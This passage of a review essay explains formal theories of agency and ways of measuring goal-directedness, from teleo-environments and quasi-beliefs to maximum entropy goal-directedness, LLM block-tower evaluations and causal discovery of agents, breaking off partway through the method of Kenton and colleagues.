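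So if being an as-if agent only meant being optimal for some teleo-environment, every system with inputs and outputs would be one. A natural remedy is to require the policy to be uniquely optimal, so that every other policy does worse. We could then predict exactly what the system will do from the attributed goal and beliefs, whereas we can't predict when the heater goes on from the hopeless thermostat's beliefs.

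McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. The stricter requirement of unique optimality therefore excludes only policies that leave some output to chance, which are not the policies one would want to exclude.

A device that tosses a fair coin to choose its single output, heads or tails, shows why chance is a problem. If success follows heads with probability h and tails with probability t, the device succeeds with probability (h + t)/2. When h is 0.8 and t is 0.2, that is 0.5, and a device that always gave heads would do better, with 0.8. When h and t are equal, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is every other policy. No values of h and t make it the only optimal policy. A biased coin doesn't help, because a weighted average of two numbers is never greater than the larger one.

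The general proof uses the same idea. If a policy is random, there is some possible history after which its next output is uncertain. One can then write it as a mixture of two other policies, π′ and π″, that differ from it only in the probabilities at that point. If α is the weight of π′ in the mixture,

S(π, ε) = α S(π′, ε) + (1 − α) S(π″, ε)

At least one of the two must do as well as π, so π is not uniquely optimal. The paper also proves that for any policy in any teleo-environment, some deterministic policy does at least as well, so an agent with unlimited memory never needs to choose actions at random.

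The other half of the theorem uses a teleo-environment that tests for one particular deterministic policy. For the thermostat starting with the heater on, each minute this environment gives a cold, mild or hot reading with equal probability, whatever the heater does, and gives success with probability 3/4. This continues as long as the device does exactly what the thermostat would do. After its first departure from that policy, the device is in the doom environment.

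The thermostat eventually succeeds with probability 1, because its chance of going n minutes without success is (1/4)ⁿ. Another device behaves the same way except that, if the first reading is mild, it turns the heater off when it should have left it on. This device never succeeds if it fails in the first minute (probability 1/4), the first reading is mild (1/3) and it fails again in the second minute (1/4). All three happen with probability 1/48, so the device succeeds with probability 47/48. Any other departure from the thermostat's policy also carries some risk of never succeeding, so only that policy succeeds with probability 1.

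This interpretation attributes absurd beliefs to the thermostat. It would have to believe that the readings are random, that the heater has no effect on them, and that it must still switch the heater in exactly this way or lose any further chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will "rarely if ever be fruitful" to explain a real agent by such a belief.

They describe the theorem as, in a sense, a no-go result for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. Unique optimality picks out only determinism, which is a poor substitute for agency. A clock that ignores its surroundings passes the test, while a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random fails. The chatbot would pass if an engineer made it always choose the most likely word, but it is hard to believe that this change would give it a goal it previously lacked.

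The theory has no way to rank the permissible attributions. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a crucial gap, because Dennett thought that treating a system as an agent is much more productive for some systems than for others. The attributions are also coarse. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49, but the theory cannot distinguish these beliefs because both describe the same state of the world. McGregor and colleagues think that accounting for such differences, and for the delays and errors in an agent's behaviour, would require substantial additions to the theory.

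### A driver without memory

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power, may solve the ranking problem. In their theory, a limited agent is one whose policy is the best within some restricted set of policies. With this restriction, coin-flipping can be the only optimal policy.

Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver on a motorway wants to leave at the second exit. All the exits look alike, and the driver has no memory and so cannot tell whether any have gone by. The only available policies are to continue with some fixed probability c at every exit. To succeed, the driver must continue once and then leave, which has probability

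c(1 − c)

The chance of success is greatest when c = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the only optimal policy for a driver without memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit. Both deterministic policies fail every time, because a driver who always continues never leaves and one who never continues leaves at the first exit.

The proof about mixtures doesn't apply here because mixing policies takes memory. If the driver tossed a coin before setting out and then either always continued or always left, that would be a mixture of the two deterministic policies, and it would always fail. Tossing a coin at every exit is a different policy, and no mixture of other memoryless policies is equivalent to it.

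With this exception, the driver's attributed beliefs no longer update properly. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated belief would be that the next exit is the right one. A memoryless driver with that belief should be more inclined to leave, but this driver still leaves only half the time. So we can attribute the original problem to the driver at the start, but not its updated versions later.

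This failure can also occur when the policy is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues give another example, in which the task is to make a special opening move and then keep repeating the latest sensor reading. A machine with only one memory state for each possible reading has none to spare for the opening move. They argue informally that the best it can do is give up remembering one of the readings. Its policy is then no longer the best available once the opening move is over.

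One condition on the restricted set of policies guarantees proper updating. Whenever the set contains two policies, it must also contain any policy that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then does what the second would have done. The set of memoryless policies doesn't meet this condition, because switching after a particular history requires remembering that history.

It remains unclear who should choose the restricted set. Any policy can be made uniquely optimal by restricting the set enough, in the extreme case to that policy alone. Memory limits can help to identify agents only if they are the system's actual limits. Those depend on how the system works inside, so using them requires looking beyond input-output behaviour.

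### Interpreting internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine's internal states. They assume we know how the machine's state changes with each input and how its output depends on its state. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the possible states of a hidden world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state matches the result of updating the previous belief by Bayes' rule.

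For example, a machine could receive the results of coin tosses and store n, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We interpret it as being unsure whether the coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three, and we assign to state n the belief that the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of the first possibility. Each time the coin lands heads, n goes up by one and the odds double, as Bayes' rule requires, because heads is twice as likely under the first possibility. Tails halves the odds in the same way, so the interpretation is consistent.

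Now suppose the counter can't go above 3. In state 3 the machine believes with probability 8/9 that the coin favours heads. After another head the probability should rise to 16/17, but the machine stays in state 3, so its belief can't change. Under this interpretation the machine is inconsistent, although it tracks the coin fairly well. Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition excludes approximate reasoning, and chose exactness to keep the concepts simple.

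Their full definition attributes a reward function to the machine as well as beliefs, and requires its outputs to be optimal given those beliefs. They combine the hidden world and the rewards in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions by someone who sees only part of the situation. They define an agent as a machine together with such an interpretation of it.

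Biehl and Virgo's theory can distinguish between systems that behave alike. Suppose two sealed boxes receive the coin tosses and give the same constant output. One contains the counter and the other nothing that changes. They are the same transducer, so McGregor and colleagues must treat them identically. In Biehl and Virgo's theory, only the box with the counter can be interpreted as learning about the coin in the way just described, because the other box has no states to represent the changing odds.

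But this doesn't exclude the lookup table, because Biehl and Virgo allow several internal states to stand for the same belief. If the table's state is the whole history of tosses, we can assign odds of 8 to 1 to every history with three more heads than tails, and the table's beliefs will then change exactly as the counter's do. As with the thermostats, only a definition that describes the machine part by part would distinguish the table from the counter.

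Consistency also seems to allow empty interpretations. If the hidden world has only one possible state, there is nothing to learn, so any machine's beliefs are consistent. If every outcome also has the same reward, any action is optimal. Consistency limits which interpretations fit a given machine, but it doesn't ensure that they are interesting.

In both theories, a permissible interpretation can be wrong about the world. A thermostat rewired from a heater to a cooling unit keeps all its interpretations, because they don't depend on what the system is connected to. Biehl and Virgo see this as an advantage because it lets them separate an agent's model of its surroundings from the surroundings themselves. An agent with a mistaken model can still reason consistently from it.

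### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a similar approach to the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though without the mathematics. He starts from a view called interpretivism or interpretationism. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains it, philosophers like Donald Davidson and Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that can be suitably interpreted as rational given those beliefs and desires. If they are right, language models plausibly have beliefs. But Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't think being interpretable in this way is enough.

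So he uses the interpretivists' definition for a new term, "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". He defines quasi-desires in the same way. For example, a chatbot that keeps suggesting Linux commands, and warns the user when a program runs only on Windows, quasi-believes that the user's computer runs Linux.

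This is a decision about how to use a word, so it cannot be false in the way a theory of belief can. People who disagree about whether machines have minds can use it to discuss what a chatbot will do next. If the chatbot quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain command would be the most helpful, it will, other things being equal, suggest that command.

Something that has quasi-beliefs may also have real beliefs. People, for example, have real beliefs, and they also have quasi-beliefs because we can interpret their behaviour in the required way. The definition leaves open whether language models have real beliefs too, and whether they are conscious. In the announcement of a talk in May 2026, Chalmers called language models "at least quasi-agents".

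A definition based on behaviour also requires us to know whose behaviour we are interpreting. One language model may generate replies in thousands of conversations at once, and a single conversation may pass from one computer to another. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to a thread, rather than the model or the hardware. A thread is a series of runs of the model in which each run receives the conversation so far. This fits a transducer quite well, since a transducer's next output also depends on the exchange up to that point.

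Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is not convinced that threads have much unity. One could in principle switch between two companies' models after every word or fragment of a word, and he expects that the replies would still make sense, but he doubts that any lasting entity would be behind them. This matters less to someone who cares only about behaviour, because the combined system has its own input-output behaviour, which we can interpret.

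### ELIZA and the villain

Congdon's main objection is that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to have. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. One could say it quasi-desired to know more about the user. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel like a matter of degree, but the "quasi-" terms apply to both. He thinks we will eventually have to find out whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

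Chalmers already accepts that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, so ELIZA can hardly be a counterexample to his view. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers calls these states "cheap" and says that they need not involve any mental states. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and as desiring to cover the floor.

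This reply is good as far as it goes. Finding something unexpected that fits a stipulated definition doesn't refute it. Applying the word "quasi-belief" to both chatbots also doesn't erase the difference between them. If someone tells ELIZA that her sister lives in Leeds and then asks where her sister lives, ELIZA will probably reply with another question. A modern language model will answer "Leeds" and may suggest a train. So we can attribute many connected quasi-beliefs to the language model and very few to ELIZA. But these are differences in the number of quasi-beliefs and how coherent they are. If Congdon is right that the important difference is of another kind, the definition doesn't capture it, and Chalmers never claimed that it would.

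Congdon also argues that a language model's quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be useful. They can reverse as soon as a user tells the model to play a villain, and he thinks we should then speak of predictions that depend heavily on context rather than of a psychological state. Chalmers answers worries of this sort by arguing that a core of consistency is enough to begin interpreting a model, even if some of its behaviour can't be interpreted this way. Whether language models are consistent enough is partly an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein tested them against interpretationism and found the data inconclusive.

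The model playing the villain may instead have one steady quasi-desire, to play whatever part the user asks for, and the request may only give it new information about the part. Both descriptions fit what the model writes. To choose between them, we need to know what makes an interpretation scheme "appropriate", a word on which the definition of quasi-belief depends heavily. If it were enough for a policy to be optimal for some teleo-environment, then by McGregor and colleagues' theorem every system would have quasi-beliefs, including one that all is lost. An appropriate scheme has to exclude the doom environment and the test built around the thermostat's own policy, which requires some standard besides optimality.

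## Goals measured by how well they predict behaviour

The theory of McGregor and colleagues gave no reason to prefer a sensible description of a thermostat to the one in which it has lost all hope. But only the sensible description helps us predict what the thermostat does. If we think it wants to keep the room at about 20 degrees, we can expect it to turn the heater on when the room gets cold.

Some researchers have used this difference to define what it is to have a goal. They propose that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps to predict its behaviour. The idea comes from Dennett, and it makes having a goal a matter of degree.

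### Agents and devices

Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curved path, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

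*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned these comparisons into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis assigns a probability to each output after each history. An agent hypothesis specifies a utility function, and the observer works out which outputs would serve it best in a given environment. Since real agents make mistakes, each agent hypothesis also includes an error rate, ε, which is the probability that the agent's output is not one of the best.

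Within each family, every hypothesis has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that a family gives to the observed outputs is the weighted average of the probabilities its members give:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, device d)
M_g = Σ w_u × P(outputs | inputs, agent with utility function u)

The observer starts by giving each family a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

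P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

For example, suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right, and we see it take ten steps to the right along a corridor. A magenta balloon lies ahead, and a red, a green and a blue one lie behind. The possible goals are the four balloons, each with a weight of 1/4. We assume, as in the paper's experiments, that a device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it.

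Neither family knows in advance what the robot will do, but both learn. The device family gives the first step to the right a probability of 1/4. It then comes to expect the same reaction to the same situation, so the later steps have probabilities of 2/5, 3/6 and so on, up to 10/13. The product of all ten is 1/286. An agent that wants the magenta balloon has an unknown error rate, so the first correct step has a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, and so on up to 10/11. That product is 1/11, and multiplying by the goal's weight gives 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore

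(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

Bends in the corridor would favour the agent family further, because at each bend the device family predicts little about what the robot will do, while the goal still predicts which way it will turn.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four balloons, following paths they had chosen. The table shows how badly each family predicted each path, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the family gave to the moves, so lower numbers are better.

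| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

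Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path to the balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The 66-step path was nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach.

Some of these verdicts depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. The path that changed direction was attributed to an agent only because the agent family for that test included agents that switch goals. Without them, the agent family scored 92.1 on that path, and the device family would have won. The only goals on the list were balloons, so the observer could not consider whether the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid walls. The method has to divide all the probability between the two families, so the random path got a 92 per cent probability of being a device's even though neither family predicted it well. Giving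 every direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would have scored 138.6, better than both.

Allowing every possible hypothesis causes a different problem. The device family could include all computer programs, with a prior weight that halves for every extra bit of length. But one of these programs is a general planner that takes any goal and works out the best actions. We could then describe any agent as a device by combining the planner with the agent's goal. This adds a fixed number of bits, which limits how far the evidence can favour an agent. One could penalise programs that take a long time to run, including the planner. But the penalty doesn't apply to the planning that agents do, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a larger penalty for complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because it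 depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without the device family. They ask how much better we can predict a system if we know its goal than if we guess at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, applies to a policy π and a utility function U:

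MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at the left or right end, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. It then goes left or right. The parts of the formula are:

- D is a decision, here whether to go left or right. The sum covers all the system's decisions.
- Pa_D is whatever directly influences the decision, here the position of the cheese.
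- |dom(D)| is the number of options, here two, so log (1/|dom(D)|) is the score of a person who guesses at random.
- π_maxent is the policy we would predict from the goal, and log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) is the score of that prediction.
- E_π is the average over what the system really does.
- The maximum is over a set of predicted policies, one for each level of success.

The predicted policies need some explanation. We don't want to count only perfect agents as having goals, so we need a prediction for clumsy ones too. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, which is the one with the highest entropy. The prediction then assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how successful it is. For a single decision d in a situation s, the predicted policies have the form

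π_maxent(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of choosing d, and β says how reliably the system chooses well. If β is 0, it chooses at random. The larger β is, the more often it takes the best option.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and that U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If we set β to the natural logarithm of 2, the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which is exactly right. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

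0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

No other β gives a higher score. For example, if we predicted that the mouse would go towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the score would fall to 0.21, because its wrong turns would surprise us more. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in their paper this mouse scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time scores 0 bits, and one that always does scores 1. The score rises slowly at first, reaching only 0.03 at 60 per cent, and is 0.71 at 95 per cent.

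They prove that the measure is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one. A system that makes ten two-way choices can therefore score up to 10 bits. The maximum grows with the number of choices because each choice is another opportunity for evidence.

The score also stays the same if we replace U with aU + b, for any numbers a and b with a ≠ 0. It should, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. An older, related method uses the formula above with β fixed at 1, so doubling the utilities gives the mouse that always finds the cheese a better score.

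Because a can be negative, a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28 for wanting it. The score indicates that the mouse's relation to the cheese is unlikely to be an accident, but not whether the mouse likes cheese or hates it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

A system's MEG score is zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. MEG uses the real effects of the outputs, so rewiring a thermostat can change its score. In the theory of McGregor and colleagues, by contrast, a thermostat keeps all its interpretations whatever it is wired to. Both ignore a system's internal workings, so all four thermostats get the same MEG score in the same room.

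### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know what a system wants, we can calculate its score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent one square further up than it intended. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and each time measured a policy that was optimal for that goal. The scores for the goal they had set were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, in natural-logarithm units. A larger goal is generally easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

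The best utility function the program found always scored between 32 and 36. Even when the goal covered four squares, the optimal policy headed for the nearest ones, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was optimal for.

Small errors had a surprisingly large effect. A policy that acted at random one step in ten scored only 2.4 when measured against the reward the researchers had set, but 26.1 against the best-fitting utility function. A likely reason is that the predicted policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was just as likely to act at random at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else.

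The search for an unknown goal has to exclude some goals. If goals can be about the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues had the same problem with their test built around the thermostat's policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting the observer choose which variables goals can be about, and by leaving out the system's actions. They say that measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes would therefore not be very insightful.

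If a system cares about something we haven't thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the amount of evidence that some chosen variables provide, and note that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the system lacks it.

The measure can't reliably separate ends from means either. Suppose the mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by moving a lever. The mouse then provably scores at least as high for the position of the lever as for the cheese.

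### Ability and willingness

A mouse with a blocked nose may want cheese as much as any other mouse, but it has to guess where the cheese is, so its MEG score is zero. MEG therefore cannot distinguish it from a healthy mouse that doesn't care about cheese, which also scores zero.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

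GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm high, and choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. A model that could average 17.8 cm but averages 17.2 cm scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A second model is worse at measuring, so it can average at most 17 cm. It achieves that average and scores 1, although its towers are lower than the first model's.

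The hard part is to find out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could divide into smaller ones and tested the model on each part separately. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, and there were four main tasks:

- In information gathering, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent.
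- In cognitive effort, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- In plan and execute, it also had to build the two towers, step by step. A fifth of its actions went wrong at random, and a fifth of the replies it got included a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

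To estimate how well the model could gather information at its full ability, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the main task 10,000 times, each time adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each model 30 times on every task with each number of blocks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. Most of the models tested did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be chance.

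Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the difference.

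The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, although the Gemini models were an exception. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but did not bring it close to its full ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

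The missing effort may not show a weak goal. As the paper acknowledges, developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing another goal quite effectively. The measure covers only the goal in the instructions. It also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model made equally little effort on both, the measure would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

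Even a willing and able agent can act on false beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model, GPT-OSS-20B, found its way to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task itself.

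But the model also picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs, although there was no door to unlock, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. The researchers guess that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. We could describe the model as pursuing one goal imperfectly or two goals at once.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a program to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of where the model took things to be. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this map. Some of the overlap must be coincidence, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Still, the result suggests that when goals are scored by behaviour alone, a false belief can look like a weak goal.

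### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It supports this with variations on the mouse example, aimed mainly at maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

In one example, there is no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as a mouse that wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved the opposite, since a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only because they all score zero, which means that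 the measure counts none of them as goal-directed towards the cheese.

The example shows that the measure can miss a goal. A mouse that keeps searching for cheese that somebody has taken away also scores zero for wanting cheese. To find out what the mouse wants, we would have to include situations where cheese is present.

In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so again random and optimal behaviour are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case, and it does, for two separate reasons. The stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese, and with only one option its maximum score is log 1, which is zero.

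In another version of the example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse can affect the outcome depends on how we describe the situation. They are right that the proposition about goals beyond a system's influence may not apply as stated, because it requires that no causal path lead from the decision to anything the utility depends on, and the mouse's choice does affect its route. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. If the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, this condition holds and the score is zero. If it also depends on how long the journey takes, one direction may be better than the other, and the score can be positive. That seems right, because a mouse that hurries towards a black hole behaves differently from one that merely falls in.

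The formula of Everitt and colleagues gives no answer for the stone or the black hole, because the random, actual and best possible results are all the same, which makes the score 0/0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method could in theory handle both cases by taking the agent's limited abilities into account.

### Two mice and goals of different fineness

None of the propositions about MEG covers the remaining two examples. In one, two mice look for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decision therefore depends on the other's, which creates a loop, but MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for causal diagrams without loops. Game theory offers ways to analyse such cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

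This is a serious practical problem, but we can still measure one mouse at a time. If the mice respond to each other's earlier moves, we can avoid the loop by treating the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment. A bluff would raise the first mouse's score if it usually led to the cheese. The score would hold only for that companion, though, and might change if the second mouse learned to recognise the bluff.

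The last example concerns how finely we specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we can distinguish a goal that consists of several conditions from one that has an extra condition added, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour.

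The measure can sometimes distinguish between goals, but only if they predict different behaviour in the situations we consider. In the grid with the cliff, the goal of reaching the nearest squares predicted the policy better than the broader goal of reaching any of the four. But if the only cheese in the corridor is cheddar, the 80 per cent mouse scores 0.28 both for wanting cheddar and for wanting cheese. To separate the two goals, we would have to offer it some Brie as well and record which cheese it got.

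### Is there an objective measure?

From these examples and similar problems with looking for goals inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework someone uses to model it. They still accept that researchers may use such measures as practical tools, provided they state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

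The score depends on someone's choice of which variables goals can be about, which options the system has and which situations count. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about their choice of variables. Once these choices are made, the score is objective, and anyone who calculates it for the 80 per cent mouse, with that corridor and that utility function, will get 0.28 bits. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are objective.

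So the examples show that a system has no single degree of goal-directedness by itself, but not that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The comparison with speed is imperfect, though. We can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the ground if we know the train's speed, but we have no such rule for converting a mouse's score for wanting cheese into its score for wanting something yellow. We would have to put a yellow sponge at one end of the corridor and white cheese at the other, and see where the mouse went.

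## The view that agents are found in a pattern of causes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Changing what lies at the end of the corridor can therefore help identify agents as well as separate two goals.

Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. They criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues because it considers only what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock as an agent.

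### Causal graphs and influence diagrams

A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Suppose a gardener waters the lawn only in dry weather. The weather affects the sprinkler and the grass, and the sprinkler affects the grass, so the graph has three arrows. On most days when the sprinkler is on, the grass is brown, although watering makes it greener. To find out what the sprinkler does, we have to switch it on or off ourselves, whatever the weather. This is called an intervention, and it removes the arrow from the weather to the sprinkler but leaves the other two.

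Each variable in such a graph is a function of its direct causes and some random noise:

V = f(direct causes of V, noise)

A hard intervention replaces the function with a fixed value, such as "on". A soft intervention replaces it with another function, such as "on when the soil is dry". An arrow runs from A to B if B changes when we change A and hold all other variables fixed.

An influence diagram is a causal graph in which someone has marked some variables as decisions and others as utilities. The graph doesn't specify how a decision depends on its causes, because the agent is free to choose that. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to do. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a short summary by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), asks how we can know that such a diagram is accurate, since modellers often just assume which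 variables are decisions.

### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Unlike the mouse in the corridor, this one gets no clue about the cheese's location before choosing.

There are three variables: the mouse's choice D, its new position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. D affects X, and X affects U. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables and pair each with a mechanism variable, which stands for how the object-level variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the iciness of the floor, the mechanism of U is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

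This allows two kinds of intervention. We can push the mouse to the left once, which changes its position without giving it a chance to prepare, or we can change the floor for the whole experiment, which changes a mechanism and lets the mouse learn about it. We return the mouse to the middle square repeatedly until its behaviour settles, then record its policy.

The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is

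going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

| What we change | Going right | Going left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| The cheese is usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| The mouse usually slips (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| We toss a coin to decide whether it gets cheese, wherever it ends up | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

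A live mouse that wants the cheese and learns about these changes will switch to turning left in the second and third cases. A clockwork mouse that always turns right gets just as much cheese in the first case, but it never switches, so only the live mouse is an agent.

In the last case, the live mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese. Changing the iciness therefore no longer affects what the mouse does, because the ice mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

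### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an influence diagram as follows:

1. For every pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. This gives all the arrows.
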